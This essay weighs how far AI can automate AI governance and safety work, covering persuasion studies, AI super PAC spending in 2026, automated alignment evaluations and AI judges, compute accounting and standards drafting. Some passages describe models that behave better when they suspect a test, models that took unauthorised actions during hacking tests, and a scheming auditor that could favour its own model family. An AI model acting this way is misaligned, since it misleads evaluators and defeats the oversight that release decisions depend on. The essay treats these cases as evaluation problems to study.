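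AI is also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI raised it by 21p.

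AI's lead over the debaters came from speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while AI wrote nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it argued. AI may therefore be less of a threat to lobbyists who meet senators in person, since it can't deliver 300 words in a second to someone who is listening.

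The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations just before a vote, when its opponents would probably be holding theirs.

These experiments gave only one side an AI persuader, so they can't show what happens when a second AI argues the opposite case to the same person. If AI makes advocacy about 1.8 times as effective (12.9/7.3), the backers' chance of winning the one-against-four contest rises from 20% to 31% when only they use it, and returns to 20% when the association uses it too. Even the one-sided gain may be smaller in real campaigns, because the experiments used paid participants and voters may not want a long argument with a chatbot. The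 results also don't show how legislators would respond, since they have often heard the arguments before and have a party to answer to.

### The super PAC contest of 2026

In the 2026 US midterm elections, supporters and opponents of AI regulation fought mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to that network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action.

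This was only partly a contest between safety advocates and industry, since the testing bill would regulate Anthropic too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI developers and wealthy individuals who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That total excludes what the companies spend on lobbying officials directly.

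Comparing $125 million with $40 million also makes the two sides' strength seem more precisely known than it is. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money for election spending. Public First Action still passed about $24 million to three super PACs, and outsiders can't tell whose money that was because the group doesn't have to name its donors.

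The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total at $21.3 million, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

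If the two networks were trying to influence AI policy, they spent over $20 million on a choice between two supporters of regulation. Leading the Future may still have benefited if other legislators decided that writing an AI law was politically risky. But Public First had shown that legislators attacked for writing one might get even more money in support.

Few of the ads made arguments about AI. Koltai describes one ad funded by Leading the Future that praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First also funded ads that supported or criticized Trump, depending on the audience. AI that argues well about policy would have been of limited use in such a campaign.

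By October, Leading the Future was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Meanwhile, a new safety group, Guardrails Alliance, reported $1.65 million in donations; another, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending; and Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

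Hashim and Irwin attribute this mainly to voters who want AI regulation, and write that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". Their newsletter isn't neutral, since its own reporting reportedly helped cause the staff backlash. But the donors' retreat is documented, and it shows that the two sides' efforts don't necessarily grow until they match, because one side's donors can leave.

### What the election results show about money

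AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker that Stan cites. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million left.

This is easy to overinterpret. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. The swing toward Democrats may explain those defeats better than the candidates' views on AI. The networks also mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

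Totals that include the cryptocurrency industry look worse for the donors. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $250 million came from crypto, so these figures are a poor measure of the AI networks.

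Counting wins can also overstate the effect of campaign spending. The main crypto network, Fairshake, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Money for a sure winner doesn't change who takes the seat. It may earn goodwill that helps the industry when a bill comes up later, but election results don't measure that.

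The same problem makes it hard to estimate $r$ from elections. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) covers all outside groups, not only those concerned with AI. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%, which suggests money helps. Yet only 44% of the $3.2 billion spent in general elections backed winners. SLF PAC spent $345 million across 14 races, and just 3% of it went to the winning side. Donors give to candidates who are likely to win anyway, which makes money look more powerful than it is, but they also spend heavily on close races, where half the money must back losers. These figures can't separate the two effects, but they count against a very high $r$, because the better-funded side would then nearly always win.

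### Which side gains more from AI

Industry can afford more AI than safety advocates can, and AI companies can run their own models without paying another company's prices. How much this helps industry depends on whether more output keeps having an effect. Suppose a committee will read at most ten briefs from each side, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the briefs read. If advocates could write two briefs before AI and industry could write eight, the advocates' chance was 20%. With AI, both sides can easily write ten, so the advocates' chance rises to 50%, even if industry could have paid for a thousand. Limits on attention therefore protect the smaller side, at least where offices can recognise and discard duplicates. Donations and advertising have no such limit, and AI doesn't increase the amount a small group can donate.

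AI companies can also use a new model before they release it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that contests of persuasion could depend on access to the most powerful AI. Their earlier experiments suggest that size alone would give a modest advantage. They estimated that ten times as much training compute would add 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect, or 17% of the 9.4-point average. In an otherwise even contest with $r = 1$, that would cut the other side's chance of winning only from 50% to 46%.

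Training methods made more difference than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A company that kept such a method secret would have a larger advantage, but perhaps not for long, because the researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the weaker of those two versions. An unreleased model might help more with work the experiments didn't cover, such as finding the clause in a bill that a court would strike down. In any case, Anthropic, which has early access to strong models, is funding the safety side too through its support for Public First.

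Public opinion currently favours the safety side. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot in November. A voter who objects to a data centre's noise and water use doesn't necessarily want outside testing of AI models. But if public sympathy made each unit of the backers' effort count four times as much, their chance in the contest of one against four would rise to 50%. AI wouldn't remove that advantage if it multiplied both sides' efforts equally. It might if the industry used AI to change voters' minds, though the effects would have to last longer than they did in the experiments.

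Opponents of a law have the advantage most likely to survive automation. The testing bill has to get through a committee, pass both chambers and be signed, but its opponents need to stop it only once. If the backers had an even chance at each of these four steps, and the steps were independent, the bill would become law about 6% of the time. To have an even chance overall, they would need to win each step 84% of the time, which takes more than five times their opponents' effort when $r$ is one. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a bill that wins easily in committee probably has support elsewhere, so the backers' disadvantage is smaller than this. Much of it would remain even if both sides had equal access to AI.

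But the industry wants a law as well. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the industry has consistently demanded one national framework that overrides state rules, after the Senate removed such a provision from legislation. Safety advocates who want to keep laws like New York's can block that framework by winning at a single step, while the industry has to win at every step to pass it. If AI strengthens both sides equally, it will probably help safety advocates more in defending existing state laws than in passing a new federal one.

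## How automatable evaluations, compute accounting and standards drafting are

If the testing bill became law, its outside testers would need tests to run, the agency would have to work out which models are large enough to be covered, and somebody would have to write a standard for good testing. All of this is technical AI governance, the technical work that supports rule-making and enforcement. The LessWrong ranking gives the whole field a single score, which hides large differences between steps.

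| Kind of work | AI does it now | AI could do it soon | Needs a person or an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Writing scenarios, running them, reading transcripts for the first time | Designing a whole test from a one-sentence aim | Choosing what matters, deciding what a result means for a release |
| Compute accounting | Estimating training compute from known figures | Collecting logs and bills and checking them against one another | Demanding records, entering a data centre |
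| Standards | Drafting text and checking its consistency | Sorting comments and suggesting compromises | Voting, giving the standard legal effect |

The last column mixes limits on what AI can do well, such as judging a release, with limits on what the rules let it do, such as voting.

### Writing and running evaluations

Testing a model's behaviour by hand means setting up a simulated setting, writing the cases, running the model, reading the transcripts and adding up the scores. Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, automates much of this. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to look for, such as whether a model will hide a failed safety check from its manager. An AI auditor then plays the manager over several turns of conversation and simulates any software the model tries to use. Anthropic explains that AI judges score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones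 to people. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Petri looks for bad behaviour of any kind. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often one particular behaviour occurs. It takes a description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the results from 1 to 10. The researchers used it to build benchmarks for four behaviours, including self-preservation and long-running sabotage, in a few days.

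To check that Bloom detects what it should, researchers secretly instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The result depends heavily on which AI investigates. When four models ran the same scenarios, most clearly brought out one planted trait, finding a gap of about six points between the altered model and the ordinary one. GPT-5 found a gap of about one point, so a tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

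AI can also do more of the evaluation design. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has agents build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks, then checks whether the substitutes still rank models in the right order. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), one agent writes difficult tasks while others try to solve them. The system keeps a revision only if AI judges accept it and the solvers' score doesn't rise. The writer could exploit a weakness specific to those solvers, so the researchers also test the tasks on extra solvers whose results the writer never sees.

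*Aligning Autoresearch* separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it, and lets a person supply either decision, in a single sentence or in detail. AI seems to need more help deciding what to measure, judging by METR's test, in which models designed no useful evaluations.

### How well AI judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined the judges' instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped Claude. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, so the judge is more useful for spotting flagrant cases than for settling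 borderline ones.

Three benchmarks also report how well people agree with one another, which makes the AI's figure easier to interpret. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether a model's response broke a stated rule. *LPS-Bench* (2026) checked whether an agent operating a computer had met a safety criterion written for that case. *PAST-Bench* (2026) had judges give open-ended scores to personal assistants.

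| Benchmark | Measure | AI with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Same verdict | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *LPS-Bench* | Same verdict | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| *PAST-Bench* | Scores within 0.25 | 68.8% | 97.9% |

The *LPS-Bench* figure slightly overstates the AI's performance because it excludes the six of 216 cases on which the two people disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. Even so, AI comes close to human consistency when it has a specific written rule to apply. It did much worse on open-ended scores. *PAST-Bench* used only one judge, MiniMax-M2.7, and a stronger model might narrow the gap, but the paper recommends having people check AI grades rather than replacing human graders with AI.

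Agreement with people also can't reveal mistakes that people and AI share, which is what Bowkis and colleagues fear most about fuzzy tasks.

### When a model suspects a test

A release decision depends on how a model will behave in use, but a test shows only how it behaves in the test. Suppose a model would deceive its users in 10% of certain situations, never does so when it suspects a test, and recognises 80% of tests. The tester will then observe deception in

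$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2\%$$

of cases, a fifth of the true rate. Correcting the figure would require knowing how many tests the model recognised, and a model can notice something without mentioning it.

Tests built on ordinary tasks are fairly easy to disguise as real use. UK AISI (2026) showed four models records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mixed with records of simulated runs on similar work. The models did little better than chance at telling them apart. But when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 could distinguish real use from tests that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research. The tests that matter most for a release may therefore be the easiest to recognise.

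A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026, models took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's tests of hacking ability. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that if a model correctly says its surroundings are simulated and then misbehaves, it is harder to know whether it would do the same in real use, since it may have thought nobody could get hurt. AISI still advises testers to treat the misbehaviour as important evidence, partly because some models say they are in a simulation when they aren't.

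Making tests more realistic helps, but so far it has taken a lot of human work. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), people read and rewrote the test instructions, for example by adding concrete names and making temptations less obvious. The team also added an AI filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the rewriting alone. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them never noticed the subtler temptations. A lower score after such a change could easily be mistaken for better behaviour.

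Petri 3.0, which Anthropic has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to develop, can run tests with the instructions and software that a model has in real use. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor access to real instructions, tools and code, then measured how often an AI judge mistook the test transcript for a real one. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on scenarios that tempt a model to cheat at coding. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. In sufficiently high-stakes scenarios, the task itself revealed that it was a test, which a more realistic setting can't fix.

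### Counting the computing power

Several AI laws define large models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above $10^{26}$. A standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 300 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens would need

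$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is more than twice the European threshold but only about a fifth of the Californian one.

A spreadsheet can do this calculation, so the hard part is getting the right numbers. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 30 billion per token, its training would take about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and fall below both thresholds. An agency has to know the model's design, which companies often keep secret, and add any later training that the law counts.

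It can check the company's answer against the hardware. Suppose the company used 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, at 40% of that speed for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The total is

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (5.2 \times 10^6) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}$$

which fits the first estimate. If the electricity bills suggested that the chips had worked at that rate for 120 days, the company would have to explain what they were doing for the other 60.

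AI could soon do most of this cross-checking, much as Forethought imagines for its treaty inspector. But it can only compare the records it receives, so someone needs the legal power to demand those records and to enter the building and count the chips. Even the seller may not know where the chips are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to the company.

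### Drafting a standard and agreeing on it

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirements. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, prepares the texts. Under the normal procedure, a draft goes to an Enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then to a Formal Vote. After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

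The standards came late. In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to their complexity, a tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources and requirements that existing international work didn't cover. He also cites the need to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. AI could have shortened the drafting and might have found contradictions between standards earlier, but it couldn't have removed the conflicts of interest between groups such as manufacturers and consumers.

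CEN and CENELEC saved time by removing one round of approval and postponing some of the arguments, which suggests that reaching agreement had caused much of the delay. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" change under which a draft skips the Formal Vote if the Enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the Enquiry's comments in the next version.

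The standard on quality management systems, a company's internal procedures for complying, shows how long the shorter route takes. In late October 2025, its Enquiry was still weeks away. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026, almost nine months later, and in force from 14 October. Neither date establishes that a company can rely on the standard for the presumption, which depends on the Commission's review.

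AI could speed up the Enquiry by grouping comments, as Britain's Consult tool does with consultation responses, and by suggesting wording that would satisfy several objectors. It will also make objections easier to write. A delegate who receives a compromise drafted by AI still has to ask companies and officials at home whether they can accept it, which could easily take longer than drafting it did.

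### Who has to sign

New laws and proposals are creating demand for people who can take responsibility for an evaluation. Illinois has gone furthest, requiring large developers from 2028 to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law and assess their internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor also gets unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part, according to Wilson Sonsini.

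No such federal law exists yet. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

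The demand for outside auditors is real, but it may not create many jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each needed 40 outside auditors, which is a guess, there would be 200 jobs, about the same as the number of AI governance researchers in the 2025 count of US organisations. Much of a compliance audit is also comparing documents with a list of obligations, which AI can do under the supervision of a few accountable partners.

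Some of the work would be much harder to automate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company assess whether its alignment techniques will still work on the models it expects to have in three, six and twelve months. They would read internal procedures, interview researchers and might run large experiments. According to the paper, this could take expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers. So the technical governance job that looks hardest to automate is one that few people could do without years of experience in technical research.

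### AI judging AI

An AI auditor may have the same faults as the model it is testing. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the concern that a scheming auditor could ask models from its own family easy questions or judge a competitor's models harshly. A judge model could be biased even if its instructions were clear. Anthropic also has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since it created Petri and Bloom and uses Claude in both to score Claude.

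The usual reply is that human auditors are too few and too slow. Petri 2.0 produces 362 transcripts for each model it tests. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 60 hours to read them, and a thorough audit might involve many times more. The federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examines would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so slow human review can result in a model being released without review.

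Using judges from different companies reduces the risk of favouritism, and Petri 2.0 has models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript. Testers can also treat a fail differently from a pass. The EA Forum post points out that an automated test can fail a model early with little human effort. People can confirm a failure by reading the transcripts that caused it, but a pass is harder to confirm because the AI might have missed something.

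People could check an AI judge's pass by reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If a reviewer reads 60 of them, which takes ten hours, and finds nothing wrong, there is 95% confidence that the judge missed problems in no more than about 5% of all the transcripts it cleared. Getting that limit down to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 transcripts, which takes 500 hours, and some dangerous behaviour may be rarer than that. People will have to rely on AI to search for rare failures, and the person who signs the audit will be vouching for that search as much as for the model.

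## What partial automation implies for where people should work

The last step in the argument for governance, from "AI can't replace people here" to "more people should work here", is weak because work can require a person without benefiting from more people. An audit may need a human signature, for example, but ten more people willing to sign wouldn't make it any better. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues that automation always leaves bottlenecks only people can clear, and that workers who move toward them protect their well-paid work. His advice is about earnings, and someone who wants to reduce AI risk also has to ask whether one more person at the bottleneck would change what happens.

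### Why people might negotiate even if AI does it better

People have a comparative advantage over AI in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than AI would. Suppose one unit of AI effort can produce either ten policy analyses or two negotiated agreements in a month, while a person can produce one of either. AI gives up five analyses for each agreement it negotiates, and a person gives up only one, so people should negotiate even though AI is better at both tasks.

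With three units of AI effort and ten people, this division yields 30 analyses and ten agreements. The opposite division yields only ten analyses and six agreements.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could keep people in good jobs even if AI outdid them at everything. This works only if AI faces a limit that people don't, and he thinks the most likely limit is computing power. In his example, an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, the human should see the patient.

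Under partial automation, people keep the jobs that aren't worth the computing power AI would need to do them, and these may not include safety work. Fortune (2026) quotes the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo as suggesting that computing power may go to critical work "such as reducing existential risks", while AI never takes over much of what people do today. Few governments would want to limit their use of AI when negotiating a treaty to prevent a catastrophe.

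The example also changes once AI effort is plentiful. Suppose each agreement needs three analyses. Three units of AI and ten people can then produce ten agreements with no effort left over, while the AI alone would produce fewer than four. With 100 units, AI could write far more analyses than ten negotiators could use, so it should negotiate as well. The best division of work then produces about 131 agreements, compared with 125 from AI alone. The ten people add 6.25 agreements in both cases, but their share of the total falls from over 60% to under 5%.

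In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a general version of this result. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. If AI did only some of the essential work, the fixed amount of human work would limit total output, so it eventually makes sense for AI to do all of it. People can still contribute, but their work is worth at most the computing power it saves, which is half a unit for the negotiator in the example. Smith replies to arguments like this that AI's time becomes more valuable as AI becomes more productive. That may keep people usefully employed, but *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs remain or what they pay.

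The important assumption for governance is that AI can do everything. Restrepo expects enough computing power to make up even for a missing human touch, and imagines an AI therapist so good that few patients would insist on a person. AI might replace lobbyists in the same way, but an AI's vote would be invalid however much computing power it had. If only people could make the agreements in the example, adding 100 units of AI would still produce only ten agreements, and an 11th negotiator would add one more instead of about 0.6. The argument for moving people into governance is therefore strongest where AI is plentiful but the rules, or the other side, require a person to complete the work.

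### Adding human and AI effort, or multiplying them

In Restrepo's model, human and AI effort multiply each other until AI can do all the essential work, after which they only add. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* makes the same distinction about alignment research. If AI contributes 90 units of research and people contribute 10, doubling the human contribution adds 10% to the total. But if people direct the AI, and the value of its work depends on how well they direct it, doubling the quality of their direction doubles the total.

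This supports Todd's case for researchers to stay while automation is partial. A commenter on the essay doubts that skilled supervision will be the bottleneck for long and would rather work on ways to oversee powerful models safely, which is also technical research.

The difference between nearly full and full automation could be very large. 80,000 Hours describes an economic model by Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, once AI can do the last tasks that needed people. If people are still needed for 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising. Wages don't measure how much good someone does, but the same reasoning applies to a researcher who makes the few decisions that AI can't.

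### How much a bottleneck slows each field

Suppose AI can't speed up a share $f$ of the work in a field, and makes the rest $k$ times faster. The field as a whole then runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{k}}$$

If 30% of governance work cannot be sped up and the rest runs ten times faster, governance work runs about 2.7 times faster overall. If only 10% of technical safety research cannot be sped up and the rest also runs ten times faster, research runs about 5.3 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, governance work would run at most about 3.3 times faster and research at most ten times faster. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the actual shares.

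Radiology is a real case with a larger $f$, and employment of radiologists has gone up. Todd told Qureshi that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that analyses images much faster raises their productivity by perhaps 20% or 30%.

After automation speeds up both fields, the work that resists automation takes 81% of the time in governance and 53% in research. If extra people could double the speed of that work, governance would go from 2.7 to 4.5 times its original pace, a gain of 68%, and research from 5.3 to 7.1 times, a gain of 36%. On these numbers, people should move to governance.

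However, extra people help only if they can speed up the bottleneck. Congress has 535 voting members, and their attention is limited however many advocates want it. Suppose three quarters of the slow part of governance is waiting for hearings, votes and floor time, and extra people can double the speed of only the remaining quarter. Governance then goes from 2.7 to 3.0 times its original pace, an 11% gain, which is much smaller than the gain for research. Governance gains more than research only if extra people can speed up about two thirds of its slow part.

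Research also involves waiting, because training runs can be long and only a few experts can judge some results. Some governance work can use more people than Congress's calendar suggests. If Segerie is right that most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, there are still hundreds of meetings to hold. An agency that has to review safety reports can use more reviewers, if someone funds them.

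### Weak links and O-rings

The time arithmetic is a special case of what economists call a weak-link model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write output as

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\sigma$, which is less than one, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Even with an infinite amount of every other task, output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest one. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula works like adding up the time that each task takes. Take a field with two equal tasks, analysis and agreement. Ten times as much analysis raises its output by 82% if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by only 19% if $\sigma$ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones.

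Jones and Tonetti applied their model to the US economy. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. In their simulations of the future, growth explodes only when AI takes over the last weak links. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor expects weak links to constrain growth less, because AI may turn out to be more general than Jones assumes.

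If the model fits AI safety, making policy analysis ever easier has a limited payoff, while enabling AI to help reach agreements that only people can reach now has a much larger one. This supports Forethought's wish for far more people to build such tools at least as well as it supports sending more people to negotiate.

A related model is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and came to illustrate weak links (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a version in which the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together. Suppose a campaign for the testing bill has five steps, with persuasion at a quality of 0.5 and the other four at 0.8. Raising persuasion to 0.6 improves the quality of the whole campaign by 0.04. If AI first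 lifts the other four steps to 0.99, the same improvement in persuasion adds almost 0.10, more than twice as much.

Gans and Goldfarb add that workers can spend the time AI saves them on the tasks that remain. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were separate, will overstate how many workers AI displaces. This applies to research too. As AI gets better at coding and running an experiment, it matters more whether someone asked a good question and read the result correctly.

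In the O-ring model, the quality of workers matters more than their number. Replacing a mediocre lobbyist with an excellent one makes the lobbying more persuasive, but adding a second mediocre lobbyist may not. A hundred engineers who moved into lobbying without a talent for it could easily achieve less than one talented lobbyist.

### When AI takes over a step that people do better

Comparative advantage can also fail to predict who does each step when steps follow one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company may give AI a step that people do better, because keeping a person there would interrupt a chain of AI steps and add another round of checking.

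Suppose a brief for a committee takes three steps: collecting other states' laws, selecting the relevant clauses and writing a comparison. A person takes 15 minutes to check AI's output each time, and AI tries again if it fails. AI gets the first and third steps right 95% of the time but the selection only 70%. Counting repeat checks, getting a correct selection from AI would take about 21 minutes of the person's time on average, while the person could select the clauses by hand in 20. Considered alone, that step should be done by a person. But a person who does it also has to check the steps before and after, for a total of about 52 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the finished comparison, AI succeeds 63% of the time and the person spends about 24 minutes on average.

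Demirer and colleagues find patterns consistent with this in records of what people use Claude for. The steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and AI more often does a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model had to supply the order of steps for most occupations, but the researchers found similar clustering in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

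A policy analyst who is still better than AI at one part of a desk study is therefore less protected from automation than that skill suggests. A private meeting with a union president offers better protection because it interrupts the chain of automated steps. The example also assumes that the final check catches earlier mistakes, which is doubtful for tasks without clear criteria for success.

### Discounting all work that AI could do later

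In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that anyone who discounts research on s-risks (possible futures that contain suffering on a vast scale) because AI can do it later should discount alignment research too. People had told him that s-risk research matters less than alignment research because aligned AI can do it if alignment goes well, and there is little hope anyway if alignment goes badly. He replies that AI companies also plan to delegate much of alignment research to AI. The same demand for consistency applies to arguments like the one for governance.

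He also considers why people should do some alignment research themselves. They need practice to recognise good work by AI, and their own work provides examples for training. Doing the research also shows how hard the problem is, which may affect whether companies should deploy certain systems at all. People also have to start the process well, because early mistakes could carry through to every later generation of AI. DiGiovanni thinks these reasons apply to s-risk research as well. He still expects alignment work to be more likely to make a difference, but by a smaller margin than people claim.

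He was not comparing technical research with governance, although he mentions reducing the race between AI companies as something that seems hard to delegate. Applied to that comparison, his demand works against moving into governance as a whole. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Work | Value if AI never does it | Chance that AI does it in time | Value after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
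| Alignment experiments | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Policy briefs | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Coalition-building | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

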